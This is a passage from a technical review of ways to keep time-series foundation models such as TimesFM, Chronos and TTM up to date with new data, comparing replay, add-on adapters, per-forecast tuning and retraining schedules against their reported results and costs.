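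Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also define forward transfer, which compares a model's accuracy on a task just before training on it with that of an untrained network. For a pretrained model, the natural baseline is the original weights. The energy and synthetic tables omit this baseline. Their first row comes after one round of fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether that round helped or harmed the forecasts for the other three datasets.

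In a companion paper, *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) ran the original TimesFM on sine-wave datasets that match the description of D1 to D4. At a horizon of 128 steps, its mean absolute error on D2 was 0.15. In the later study, TimesFM had an RMSE of 0.99 on D2 after fine-tuning on D1. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test used a different error measure and a context twice as long, but a gap this large suggests that one round of fine-tuning on simple waves badly damaged the model's forecasts of other simple waves.

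Fine-tuning on data from other sources is also unpredictable with larger collections. In *Adapting Time Series Foundation Models through Data Mixtures*, Lee, Ponti and Storkey (2026) fine-tuned a small Chronos model on six datasets and tested it on ten others. A single LoRA adapter trained on all six datasets made forecasts worse than the original model's on five of the ten, but cut the scaled error from 3.49 to 1.06 on a software monitoring dataset. Averaging six adapters, each trained on one dataset, gave worse forecasts than the original model on all ten. Both methods mixed pretraining data into the training to limit forgetting.

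### Dark experience replay

Karaouli and colleagues then repeated the sequences with dark experience replay, a method that Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, developed for image classifiers. Its buffer holds past contexts and the forecasts the network made from them at the time. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch $B$ of pairs from the current dataset and a batch $B'$ of stored contexts and forecasts from the buffer.
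2. Run the network on both.
3. Add the usual loss on the new pairs to a penalty for departing from the stored forecasts.
4. Update the weights to reduce the total.
5. Decide at random whether the new contexts, with the forecasts just made for them, should enter the buffer.

The combined loss is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{(x',z')\in B'}\big\|f_\theta(x')-z'\big\|^2$$

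where $z'$ is a stored forecast and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The random choice in step 5 follows a rule called reservoir sampling. Once the buffer is full, the $n$th example enters with a probability equal to the buffer's size divided by $n$ and replaces a random older one. At any moment, every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. With 200 places and four datasets of equal length, the first dataset fills all 200 during its own round, about 100 after the second, 67 after the third and 50 at the end.

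Replay nearly eliminated forgetting. On the synthetic data, backward transfer fell to 0.15 for SAMformer and to 0.08 or less for the pretrained models. The final average error fell from 2.28 to 1.29 for SAMformer (1.19 in the text, but the four errors in the table average 1.29), from 1.13 to 0.65 for TimesFM, and to 0.75 for both Chronos models. The next table gives the energy results, first without replay and then with it. Its last column, calculated from the published tables, is the average error on each new dataset just before the network trained on it.

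| Model | Forgetting | Final average error | Error on the next dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMformer | 0.45 → 0.02 | 1.69 → 1.47 | 1.33 → 1.43 |
| Chronos, smaller | 0.52 → −0.04 | 1.83 → 1.44 | 1.49 → 1.46 |
| Chronos, larger | 0.33 → −0.05 | 1.66 → 1.44 | 1.43 → 1.43 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.25 → −0.03 | 1.65 → 1.43 | 1.38 → 1.45 |

With replay, SAMformer nearly matched models that have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights. But replay did not clearly improve any model on the next dataset, and it made SAMformer and TimesFM somewhat worse. On the synthetic data, SAMformer's error on the next dataset rose from 1.69 to 2.12, while the pretrained models' errors hardly changed.

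Replay also made new datasets harder to learn. Right after training on D4, SAMformer's error on it was 2.09 with replay and 1.20 without, and the larger Chronos's was 1.18 and 0.71. Part of the drop in backward transfer therefore reflects weaker learning, since a model that learned less from a dataset has less to forget. Weaker learning also helps explain some of the negative backward transfer values, which Karaouli and colleagues interpret as datasets helping each other. On solar output, the larger Chronos started with an error of 1.32 with replay and 1.08 without. The error with replay later fell to 1.15, which is still above 1.08.

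Buzzega and colleagues warn of one likely cause. The buffer stores the network's forecasts at the time, and those made just after a sudden shift still follow the old pattern. When a market opens beside the ice cream kiosk, the network's first forecasts for Sunday are too low. If they enter the buffer, later training steps pull the network back towards them. They therefore proposed a second version, DER++, which also stores the true values and adds an ordinary loss on them. For forecasting this takes very little extra memory, but Karaouli and colleagues tested only the first version.

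### Why a new dataset differs from drift

The kiosk example also shows why these results carry over only partly to a rolling schedule on one series. When a network is trained on solar output and then on household consumption, what it learned about solar output remains valid, as do the stored solar forecasts. But when the dependence of future values on the context changes within one series, the old and new data imply different forecasts for the same context. The network cannot fit both, and replaying the old examples only slows its adaptation unless the old conditions return.

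The datasets are also not in chronological order. The household series ends in 2024 and the wind series begins in 2021, so a network that moved from household to wind data went from 2024 back to 2021. A forecaster with a single series never goes back like this. The next data in a single series usually resemble the newest segment, so a large error on unseen data, like the one on wind after solar, is less likely.

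People who forecast several series, rather than one drifting series, can also keep a separate network for each. Independent training gave SAMformer an average error of 1.35 on the energy data, the lowest in the table and well below its 1.47 with replay. Four copies of SAMformer have fewer than half a million weights in total, while four copies of TimesFM would have two billion. Xie and colleagues list the accumulation of model copies for different domains as a drawback of full fine-tuning.

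Forgetting can also matter within drifting streams, but its effect differs between variables. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026), plain fine-tuning on weather and pollution streams did better than a frozen model for temperature, worse for wind speed, and showed no consistent benefit for fine particles. Replay methods did better, but ordinary replay became less effective as new samples pushed the original ones out of the buffer, as in the reservoir example. To counter this, the paper's proposed method keeps older and newer samples in separate parts of the memory.

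### Are pretrained models worth their cost here?

Karaouli and colleagues conclude that a small model with replay may make a large pretrained one unnecessary. Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite from their flight and bike data, and recommend that researchers improve the fine-tuning of pretrained models instead of developing small specialised ones.

The energy sequence provides the strongest evidence for small models. SAMformer has about one five-thousandth as many weights as TimesFM, and with replay their final results were within 3% of each other. The companion paper compared them on the household series alone, with a context and horizon of 128 days. SAMformer had a mean absolute error of 4.28, averaged over five runs, against 4.49 for fine-tuned TimesFM. The small network did slightly better even though pretraining should help most when data are this scarce.

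However, the companion paper also reports zero-shot results for the household with the same context and horizon. TiReX, another pretrained model, had an error of 3.78, lower than both. The paper does not say whether all the tests covered the same days, but if they did, the best pretrained model beat the small network without any training on the household.

The main evidence for pretrained models comes from sequential training without replay. Liu and colleagues found that it hurt small networks more than pretrained ones, and that even Time-MoE without fine-tuning beat the incrementally trained small networks on the bike data. Karaouli and colleagues also found on synthetic data that SAMformer forgot the most, and even with replay its final error was about twice that of the pretrained models. The sine waves in these tests may favour pretrained models, though, because their pretraining data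 include similar synthetic series.

To explain the disagreement, Karaouli and colleagues suggest that the data in the other study may not have shifted enough to hurt the pretrained models. This doesn't fit the flight series, where air traffic collapsed in 2020 and the pretrained models' errors spiked. The studies differ more obviously in their methods, since Liu and colleagues did not test replay or SAMformer. Each study used only one or two real series or sequences, and neither repeated its continual-learning runs to show how much the results vary.

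*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) suggests that the advantage of pretrained models depends on the domain. It compares thirteen methods on data from 2026, chosen to postdate the pretrained models. Without fine-tuning, pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. Their largest gain over the best classical method, 28%, was on weekly Wikipedia page views, and page views make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data. On hourly electricity data from Denmark, the classical Theta method, which extrapolates a smoothed trend, had a scaled error of 1.05, compared with 1.16 for the best pretrained model and at least 1.23 for neural networks trained only on the electricity data.

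So pretraining may offer little on the energy sequence, and Karaouli and colleagues' conclusion probably holds for similar series. Their result is much weaker evidence about domains that the pretraining data cover well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's explanation is tentative, because Wikipedia is the only domain in their test that they tie to a model's training data, and its page views also differ from the other series in having many sudden bursts.

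### Leaving earlier learning fixed

Replay keeps changing the same weights and tries to limit forgetting. Another approach freezes what the network has learned and adds a new part for each new condition. *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Abeywickrama, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, PACT, which classifies time series instead of forecasting them. In the paper's main example, a model diagnoses bearing faults in a machine that runs under loads and speeds that change and later recur.

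PACT freezes the pretrained network, which turns each series into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the classifier on top of it. It divides the embedding space into regions. For each new operating condition, it uses a few labelled examples to train a small low-rank correction in each region, then freezes those corrections. A small gating network estimates which condition an input comes from and blends the corrections accordingly. The gate can always apply no correction, so inputs that the original model handles well can keep their original embeddings.

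On bearing faults, with labels for 5% of each new condition's training data, PACT reached an average score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning only the classifier on each condition in turn reached 0.77 and lost about a quarter of its best score on earlier conditions, whereas PACT lost 0.2%. A simple replay method that stores embeddings and their labels beat PACT on two of the three activity-recognition datasets, and DER++, another replay method, beat it on sleep staging. When PACT and the simple replay method could each store only 512 old embeddings, the simple method beat PACT on four of the five datasets.

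Freezing does not guarantee that old predictions stay the same. PACT retrains its gates after every new condition, using stored embeddings, and a gate that fails to distinguish two conditions can apply the wrong correction. PACT also assumes that the relationship between inputs and labels does not change, so it does not cover changes like the Sunday market. No one has shown that it works for forecasting.

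Lee and colleagues offer a closer equivalent for forecasting. Their method, MixFT, groups similar training windows, even across datasets, and trains a separate LoRA correction for each group. It forecasts with the correction whose group best matches the context. With two groups, it did worse than Chronos without fine-tuning by at least 0.01 on only one of the ten test datasets. They trained the corrections once and did not update them as new data arrived. In a rolling schedule, the user would also have to decide whether each new segment needs its own correction or should update an old one.

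## Comparisons with cheaper ways of using new data

Repeatedly fine-tuning a large network takes a lot of compute, and several groups have proposed ways to use new data that take less. Some keep the pretrained weights frozen and correct the forecasts with a small add-on model. Others put the new data into the network's input, or train a small correction for a single forecast. Researchers have mostly compared these methods with a frozen model, so there is little direct evidence on whether they beat incremental fine-tuning.

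| Method | What changes | Cost of using new data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF | A small linear model, blended with the frozen forecast | 0.38 seconds per update on two CPUs | Zero-shot, one-off and repeated fine-tuning |
| ORTCL | The shallow layers of the network | Fine-tuning on 1% of each segment, then matrix calculations | Zero-shot, repeated fine-tuning, separate fine-tuning per segment |
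| TAFAS | Add-on modules before and after the network | Training the modules after each seasonal cycle | The same forecaster, frozen |
| In-context examples | Only the input | A longer input for every forecast | Zero-shot and one-off fine-tuning |
| SWIFT | A LoRA correction for one forecast | About 7 seconds, apparently per forecast | Zero-shot, one-off LoRA, a version of TAFAS |

### A linear model beside the frozen one

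*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* presents ELF, which was named AdapTS in the preprint. The figures below are from the preprint.

Every 200 time steps, ELF refits a linear forecaster, which multiplies the last 520 observations by a matrix of weights to produce the whole horizon. If the rows of $X$ are past contexts and the rows of $Y$ are the values that followed them, the weights have an exact formula:

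$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The calculation needs no gradient descent or stored history, because the running totals $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}Y$ contain everything it uses. Each refit gives the same result as retraining on all the data so far, in any order. The linear model therefore avoids catastrophic forgetting, but it counts a year-old observation as much as yesterday's.

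ELF then blends the linear forecast with the frozen model's. Let $A_n$ and $B_n$ be the total errors (measured by MASE) of the frozen and linear models over the first $n$ updates. The blend is

$$w_n=\frac{e^{-\eta A_n}}{e^{-\eta A_n}+e^{-\eta B_n}},\qquad \hat y=w_n\,\hat y_{\text{frozen}}+(1-w_n)\,\hat y_{\text{linear}}$$

with $\eta=0.5$. Suppose the frozen model's error is 1.1 and the linear model's is 0.9 at every update. The frozen model's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.475 after one update and to 0.27 after ten. If a shift then swaps the two errors, this weight needs another ten updates to get back to 0.5. A weight based on only the last five updates would be back above 0.5 after three. ELF computes both a slow weight and a fast one, and combines them with a third weight that it sets by the same rule. Each variable in the series gets its own weights.

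A standard theorem limits how badly the slow weight can do. If the loss is convex and always lies between 0 and 1, the blend's losses $\ell_k$ satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell_k\;\le\;\min(A_n,B_n)+\frac{\ln 2}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{8}$$

The frozen model is one of the two forecasters in the blend, which bounds how much worse the blend can do than zero-shot use. Incremental fine-tuning has no such guarantee, but the bound is loose in practice. The hourly electricity transformer series ETTh1 has 17,420 steps, or about 87 updates, so the last two terms add up to 6.8, or 0.08 per update. ELF's actual gains for TTM on that series were only 0.006 to 0.019. MASE can also exceed 1, which loosens the bound further. The bound compares the blend with the model that is better over the whole period, which may not be the better one after a shift.

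In the preprint's experiments, ELF improved all five pretrained models on every dataset and horizon tested. The datasets covered transformer temperatures, weather, solar power, electricity and road traffic. TTM's error on ETTh2 at a horizon of 336 steps fell by only 0.2%, while TimesFM's error on the weather dataset at the same horizon fell from 3.08 to 1.49. VisionTS, a model pretrained on images, improved by more than 10% on average. The experiments used small versions of Chronos and Moirai, which probably left more room for improvement than the largest current models would.

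On ETTh1 with Chronos, the frozen model's weight tended to fall over time for most variables. As data accumulated, a linear model fitted to the series came to forecast better than the frozen model.

### When TTM kept training

The ELF paper also tested fine-tuning TTM at every update, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons with the procedure. Every 200 steps, TTM was trained on 600 examples, of which 200 were recent and 400 were drawn at random from everything seen so far (a form of replay). The newest 200 examples were used only for early stopping. The table below compares this with the paper's one-off fine-tuning of TTM, described earlier.

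The table gives the average MASE over four transformer datasets and three horizons. The zero-shot and one-off averages are calculated from the twelve individual results in the preprint.

| Way of using TTM | Average MASE | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.70 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned once | 1.84 | none after the first |
| Fine-tuned every 200 steps, with replay | 1.746 | 911.52 |
| ELF | 1.673 | 0.38 |

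One-off fine-tuning was worse than zero-shot use in all twelve cases. Repeated fine-tuning had an error 5% lower than one-off fine-tuning but still 2.5% higher than zero-shot use, so in this experiment not fine-tuning at all would have been better.

According to the preprint's text, the repeated fine-tuning test used ETTh1 at a horizon of 96, but according to the caption it covered all four datasets and three horizons. The numbers fit the caption, because ELF's twelve results average 1.67, while its error on ETTh1 at 96 steps was 1.067. The preprint also reports a 5.89% advantage for ELF over repeated fine-tuning, but the two averages differ by only 4.2%. The 5.89% could be an average of the percentage gains in individual cases.

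The averages depend heavily on ETTh2, which contributes more than half of the zero-shot total because its errors are so large. The preprint does not break down the repeated fine-tuning results by dataset, so that method may have beaten zero-shot use on some datasets.

The training sets were also small, since 600 overlapping examples contain far less information than 600 independent ones. On hourly data, the starting points of 200 new examples span about eight days, less than the longest horizon of two weeks. Larger segments might have given a better result. TTM is also a very small model, and the outcome may differ for models with a hundred times as many weights.

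An update that takes 15 minutes on two CPUs is practical for one hourly dataset if it happens every 200 hours. But updating a thousand such datasets would take about 253 hours of computing in each 200-hour round, while ELF would take less than seven minutes.

### Rotating the shallow layers

Researchers have compared one other method, ORTCL, with repeated fine-tuning. ORTCL's advantage over zero-shot forecasting shrank somewhat in later segments. Lin and colleagues changed only the shallow layers because attention in Timer, their main pretrained model, was concentrated in the first two of its seven layers.

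After the initial fine-tuning on each segment's 1% sample, ORTCL records the inputs and outputs of the layers it will edit. The input rotation maps the old and new inputs into the part of the space that the original weight matrix already uses. ORTCL then finds the output rotation that brings the results as close as possible to the recorded outputs, which is a classical least-squares problem with an exact solution. Because it needs the recorded inputs and outputs from the previous segment, ORTCL is a kind of replay that goes back one segment.

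Lin and colleagues compared ORTCL with four methods for repeated fine-tuning. ORTCL's error was about 3% lower than that of Storm, usually the best of the four, on average over the 16 combinations of dataset and segment, calculated from the published errors. For models updated monthly or quarterly, that gain may not justify a more complicated method.

It is also unclear how much the rotations contribute. Lin and colleagues tested the method without the input rotation and, separately, without the output rotation. Removing the output rotation raised the mean absolute error by about 11% on both electricity and traffic data. But the two rotations are designed to work as a pair, so removing one could leave the layer badly misaligned. It would have been more useful to remove both and keep only the fine-tuning on the 1% sample.

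### Learning before the horizon is over

Long horizons delay incremental fine-tuning because a training pair is complete only after the whole forecast window has been observed. *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces TAFAS, which uses the part of the outcome that has already arrived. TAFAS freezes the forecaster and trains two add-on modules, one that adjusts the forecaster's input and one that adjusts its output.

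Suppose that on day 600 a user forecasts electricity demand, which has a weekly cycle, for the next 30 days. TAFAS finds the cycle with a Fourier transform of the context and waits seven days. On day 607 it compares the first seven forecast values with actual demand, and trains the modules on that error and on the errors of older forecasts whose full outcomes are known. It then recalculates the forecasts for day 608 onwards.

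For one variable with context $x$, the input module computes

$$x'=x+\tanh(\alpha)\,(Wx+b)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ start at zero, so the module initially leaves the input unchanged, and $\alpha$ controls how much the module changes it. The output module adjusts the forecast in the same way.

The modules can be large because each variable needs an $L\times L$ matrix for the input and an $H\times H$ matrix for the output. With seven variables and a context and horizon of 96 steps, they have about 129,000 weights. At a horizon of 720, they have 3.7 million, many more than the small transformers in the earlier comparisons. The add-on therefore has the most weights to fit at long horizons, where the delay is also worst.

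Kim and colleagues report the largest gains at long horizons. For iTransformer on ETTh1, TAFAS cut the mean squared error by about 1% at a horizon of 96 and by 10% at 720. With Chronos, it cut the error on unseen data by up to 45%. Most of their tests use forecasters trained on data from the same dataset, and they mainly compare TAFAS with the same forecaster left frozen.

The recalculation step tilts that comparison somewhat in favor of TAFAS. TAFAS revises its forecast for day 630 on day 607, while the frozen forecaster made its forecast on day 600. In practice, a user could rerun the frozen model on day 607 with seven more days of context and very little extra computation. Comparing TAFAS with this refreshed forecast would show how much of the gain comes from the modules.

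*SWIFT* includes an independent test of the approach on four pretrained models: Chronos 2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2 and TiRex. The test makes ten gradient updates on recent windows before a single forecast, with no later revision. The updates lowered the MASE in 18 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, but they lowered the weighted quantile loss, which scores the whole predicted range, in only 11. Some failures were severe. Moirai 2's MASE rose from 0.56 to 0.82 on hourly transformer data, and TiRex's quantile loss nearly doubled on exchange rates.

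### Putting new data in the input

Zero-shot models already receive new data through the context. In-context fine-tuning, which Sen and Zhou used for TimesFM, adds example series alongside that context. After one round of continued pretraining, the weights stay fixed, and the user adapts the model by choosing the examples. For a kiosk next to a new Sunday market, useful examples might be the sales of other kiosks before and after a market opened nearby.

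Sen and Zhou report that putting examples in the model's input gives accuracy similar to that of fine-tuning on each target dataset. This makes the method attractive for users with little computing power, but they compared it with one round of fine-tuning, not with rolling updates. The examples also take up room in the input. Xie and colleagues point out that when retrieval methods add past segments to the input, these segments compete with the target's own history for limited space.

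Retrieval methods choose the examples by searching a database for past stretches that resemble the current one. The search takes time and memory at every forecast. TS-Memory (2026) avoids this by searching in advance. As Xie and colleagues describe it, the method finds the nearest neighbours of each training window, builds target quantiles from what happened after them, and trains a small add-on to reproduce the correction that the search would have made. The add-on then adjusts the frozen model's forecasts without any search.

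A retrieval database holds only past data, so a window from a new regime is unlikely to have a close neighbour in it. For example, the kiosk's records contain nothing like a market Sunday until the first one has happened. TS-Memory adds another delay because its add-on must be retrained before it reflects new data. To use it on a drifting series, a forecaster would need an update schedule much like the one for incremental fine-tuning, though with far fewer weights to train. According to the survey, TS-Memory has been tested by training on one part of a dataset and scoring on another, or by moving between domains, so the tests do not cover repeated updates.

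### Training for one forecast at a time

SWIFT starts from the pretrained weights for every forecast, so errors from earlier updates cannot accumulate. It takes these steps:

1. Take the latest stretch of the series, often one seasonal cycle, and search the series' own history for stretches with a similar shape whose following values are already known.
2. Draw 15 of these, favouring the most similar, and add the five newest complete pairs.
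3. Train a new LoRA correction on the 20 pairs for 15 steps.
4. Forecast with and without the correction, and move the result towards the frozen forecast if the two differ by more than a set tolerance.

The table shows the MASE for Chronos 2 on six datasets with at least 2,048 past observations. The LoRA column gives the results of one-off fine-tuning for one epoch on each dataset's whole training split.

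| Dataset | Zero-shot | One-off LoRA | TAFAS version | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity (ERCOT) | 0.628 | 0.559 | 0.553 | 0.546 |
| Australian electricity | 1.829 | 1.815 | 1.627 | 1.594 |
| Exchange rates | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.652 | 0.573 |
| Transformers, 15-minute | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.722 | 0.716 |
| Transformers, hourly | 0.839 | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.792 |
| Road traffic | 0.819 | 0.844 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

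SWIFT lowered the MASE by an average of 6.3% for Chronos 2 and 6.4% across all four models. It beat zero-shot use in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The gains for Chronos 2 were smaller on two broader benchmarks, at 2.1% on fev-bench and 1.3% on GIFT-Eval. The experiment did not continue training any model from one period to the next, so it provides no comparison with incremental fine-tuning.

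SWIFT took 6.8 seconds on average and one-off LoRA took 51.4 seconds, but these times may not cover the same amount of work. The operations included in SWIFT's time are those of a single forecast, whereas one LoRA run serves a whole dataset. If SWIFT's time is indeed per forecast, LoRA takes less total time from about the eighth forecast onwards. A shop that forecasts thousands of products every night would then spend far more computing time on SWIFT than on fine-tuning once a month.

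An ablation compared versions of the method that each trained on 20 pairs. The average gain in MASE was 6.3% with both retrieved and recent pairs, 5.1% with only retrieved pairs, and 2.1% with only recent pairs. On these datasets, old stretches that resembled the present were better training material than the newest data. Incremental fine-tuning without replay lacks this advantage because it trains only on the newest segment. Ordinary replay adds old examples, but it draws them at random rather than by similarity.

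The method description also mentions supplying the selected pairs to the network as extra inputs during forecasting, but the formal algorithm includes only the usual context. If the network did receive the pairs, part of the gain may come from the richer input rather than the training. Testing a version that receives the pairs without any weight updates would show whether it does.

### Objectives that limit overfitting to the past

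Another approach keeps the fine-tuning but changes the loss. SWIFT makes two such changes. One adds a loss on the Fourier transform of the forecast, which measures how well the forecast reproduces cycles of different lengths. Frequencies that account for most of the error get full weight, and the others get a tenth of that weight. This is meant to make the network learn the main cycles and ignore noise, but noise can also cause large errors, so the rule does not always pick the repeatable cycles. Removing the frequency loss cut the average improvement in MASE from 6.3% to 4.4%.

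The other change is an anchor, a penalty on departing from the frozen model's forecasts for the same inputs. It resembles dark experience replay, but the targets always come from the pretrained model, so they cannot drift from round to round. Removing the anchor reduced the gain only slightly, from 6.3% to 6.0% in MASE and from 7.0% to 6.2% in quantile loss. It probably has little effect when training lasts 15 steps and starts over each time. It might matter more over ten rounds of incremental fine-tuning, where nothing else holds the weights near their pretrained values, but the SWIFT experiments did not test this.

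Changing the training loss can improve one measure of accuracy and worsen another. Chronos originally forecast by assigning probabilities to a set of value ranges, and its standard loss penalises a near miss as much as a distant one. Xie and colleagues describe a replacement based on the Wasserstein distance, which penalises distant misses more. This loss made point forecasts more accurate but could worsen the quantile loss. A forecaster who needs reliable ranges, for example to decide how much stock to hold, should check both measures before adopting a new loss.

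### Does fine-tuning make Chronos 2 worse?

*SWIFT* justifies its approach partly by stating that fine-tuning Chronos 2 can reduce accuracy on some datasets, citing the survey by Xie and colleagues. The survey supports this only indirectly. The relevant passage is about forecasting how business processes change and does not mention Chronos 2. It reports that the gains from fine-tuning vary between datasets and can disappear on small or complex ones.

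The statement is nevertheless correct. In the table above, one-off LoRA raised Chronos 2's error on three of the six datasets, by 2% to 6%, and lowered it on the other three, by as much as 15% on hourly transformer data. The earlier results from Laglil and colleagues on small datasets and from *FETS Benchmark* on energy series also support the statement, although Laglil and colleagues found that LoRA improved Chronos 2 by 2% on medium-sized datasets.

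The two studies differ on what predicts whether fine-tuning succeeds. Laglil and colleagues point to the amount of data. In the energy comparison, the length of a series had almost no relation to the effect of fine-tuning (a correlation below 0.1), but fine-tuning tended to help more where the frozen model's zero-shot error was high (a correlation of 0.39). The findings may be compatible, because Laglil and colleagues measured the size of whole datasets from many domains, while the energy comparison measured the length of individual series.

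A user with many series could therefore start by fine-tuning only those that the frozen model forecasts badly. But a correlation of 0.39 is too weak to rely on alone, so the user would still need to test whether fine-tuning helps each series, using data from after the fine-tuning period.

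## How often to update: schedule studies and practice

Researchers have hardly studied how often to fine-tune a pretrained forecasting model. In the one direct test, fine-tuning TTM every 200 steps took about 15 minutes each time and left it less accurate than the frozen model. There is much more evidence about smaller models retrained from scratch, and some of it applies to fine-tuning.

### Ten retail models on ten schedules

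Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared retraining schedules on daily sales for 28,298 product-store combinations at Walmart and weekly sales of 15,053 products, mostly from online sellers. Five of the ten models were machine-learning methods, such as linear regression and XGBoost, and the other five were neural networks. Each was a global model, meaning one set of weights served every series in the dataset.

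The schedules ranged from retraining every week to no retraining during a final test year. Between retrainings the weights stayed fixed, but the models still received the latest sales as inputs. Each retraining used all the data so far and started from scratch, rather than from general pretrained weights or the model's previous weights, so the study did not test incremental fine-tuning.

The table shows averages of Zanotti's published results across the eight models he ran on the Walmart data. Both errors are scaled, and lower is better. The cost is his estimate for a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores that pays $3.50 per hour of computing.

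| Retraining | Error of point forecasts | Error of quantile forecasts | Computing cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | 0.806 | 0.263 | $755,000 |
| Every 30 days | 0.808 | 0.265 | $380,000 |
| Every 180 days | 0.807 | 0.270 | $278,000 |
| Never | 0.805 | 0.271 | $270,000 |

The point forecasts were as accurate after a year without retraining as with weekly retraining. The quantile forecasts got about 3% worse on average, and about 5% worse for two of the networks. Zanotti built the quantiles from each model's past errors on a validation set, so part of this decline may come from outdated error records rather than outdated weights. A user could refresh those records without any training.

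Retraining monthly instead of weekly cut XGBoost's computing time by 71%, but the simplest neural network's by only 31%. This is probably because forecasting takes the same time whatever the retraining schedule, and it made up more of the network's total. One training run of the network took about 136 seconds and a year of daily forecasts about 10,500 seconds, compared with about 280 and 880 seconds for XGBoost. Large pretrained models are also slow to forecast, so a sparser schedule may save little time. Timing training and forecasting separately would show how much it could save.

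On the weekly data, forecasts often improved with less retraining. The point error of NHITS, a neural network designed for long horizons, fell from 1.705 with weekly retraining to 1.556 with retraining every four weeks and 1.451 with none. Zanotti does not explain why an older model should be more accurate. Some models seem to have trained badly. Two networks had an error of exactly 1.960 on all ten schedules, which suggests they learned little from the data, and linear regression had an error of about 7.5. How well each model was set up therefore affected the error much more than the schedule did.

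Zanotti assumed that demand was stable in both datasets, which he names as a limitation. Before averaging, he also dropped the almost 0.5% of series with the most extreme errors. This is common practice, but it may have removed some of the series that changed abruptly. The results show that frequent retraining is unnecessary when little changes, but they provide much less evidence about series under distribution shift.

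### Forecasts that keep changing

Retraining also changes forecasts that people have already acted on. If Monday's forecast for next month's sales is 500 and Tuesday's is 430, a shop may have to revise its orders even if neither forecast is better than the other. A common measure compares the forecasts that a model issues for the same dates on two consecutive days:

$$\text{sMAPC}=\frac{200}{H-1}\sum_{j=1}^{H-1}\frac{|\hat y_{t+j\mid t}-\hat y_{t+j\mid t-1}|}{|\hat y_{t+j\mid t}|+|\hat y_{t+j\mid t-1}|}$$

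Here $\hat y_{t+j\mid t}$ is the forecast for day $t+j$ made on day $t$. A value of zero means the forecasts did not change.

In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) reran the schedules with this measure and added 2,557 daily series from finance, industry and other fields. He also included exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two classical methods that fit a separate model to each series. The table gives results on the added series, first with weekly retraining and then with none.

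| Model | Point error | Change between consecutive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.61 → 5.45 | 0.014 → 0.000 |
| ARIMA | 1.62 → 5.67 | 0.014 → 0.000 |
| Linear regression, global | 1.58 → 1.58 | 0.013 → 0.013 |
| N-BEATS, global neural network | 1.63 → 1.50 | 0.015 → 0.016 |
| TCN, global neural network | 2.28 → 1.73 | 0.021 → 0.015 |

Zanotti concludes that global models need less retraining because they learn from many series at once. The zeros in the last column suggest another explanation. A classical model whose forecasts never change is not using new data, so by the end of the test it was forecasting from observations up to a year old, while the global models kept receiving recent values as inputs. The comparison would have been fairer if exponential smoothing had updated its current level without re-estimating the rest of the model.

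Less frequent retraining made forecasts steadier for only some global models. On the Walmart data, moving from weekly to monthly retraining cut the change between consecutive forecasts from 0.120 to 0.039 for the tree-based CatBoost and from 0.497 to 0.086 for TCN, but the change rose slightly for N-BEATS. A model can also produce steady forecasts by ignoring the data, as the classical models did, so steadiness is worth comparing only between models of similar accuracy. Zanotti recommends retraining about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks for weekly data.

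### What carries over to fine-tuning

The comparison with classical methods probably applies to pretrained models, because they also adapt through their context without an update. Many pretrained models produce quantiles directly, so it is worth checking whether their point and quantile forecasts also degrade differently between updates.

Zanotti found that frequent updates did little harm to accuracy on the Walmart data, but this may not hold for incremental fine-tuning, because each round uses much less data and its errors can carry over to the next.

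A user who retrains every second month instead of every month loses no data, because the next retraining includes all of it. With incremental fine-tuning, however, a user who skips a month must decide whether the next segment should cover both months or only the latest. Zanotti lists incremental learning as future work.

### Weighing the cost of an update

An update costs computing time, but it also takes staff time to check the new model and carries some risk of a faulty release. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put these costs and the cost of errors on one scale. In slightly simplified notation, the total to minimise over $T$ periods is

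$$C=\alpha\,n+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

where $n$ is the number of updates, $\varepsilon_t$ is the error in period $t$ of whichever model is in use, and $\alpha$ is the cost of one update divided by the cost of one unit of error.

Regol and colleagues forecast a model's future errors to decide when to update it. They fit a simple regression to a record of how models trained at different dates performed on later data. The regression predicts a model's error from its training date, the test date, the gap between the two, and measures of how far the data have shifted. At each period, the method estimates the total cost of updating now and of keeping the current model, including the updates that the same rule would choose later in each case. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two estimates, which penalizes an option whose cost is very uncertain.

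Suppose a wholesaler has four months of forecasts left to make. Each percentage point of error costs €100 a month, and an update costs €500, so $\alpha=5$. The current model will have errors of 12%, 13%, 14% and 15%. A new model will have an error of 10% in its first month, rising by one point each month after that.

| Updates | Errors in months 1–4 | Cost of errors | Cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
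| None | 12, 13, 14, 15 | €5,400 | €0 | €5,400 |
| Month 1 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | €4,600 | €500 | €5,100 |
| Month 2 | 12, 10, 11, 12 | €4,500 | €500 | €5,000 |
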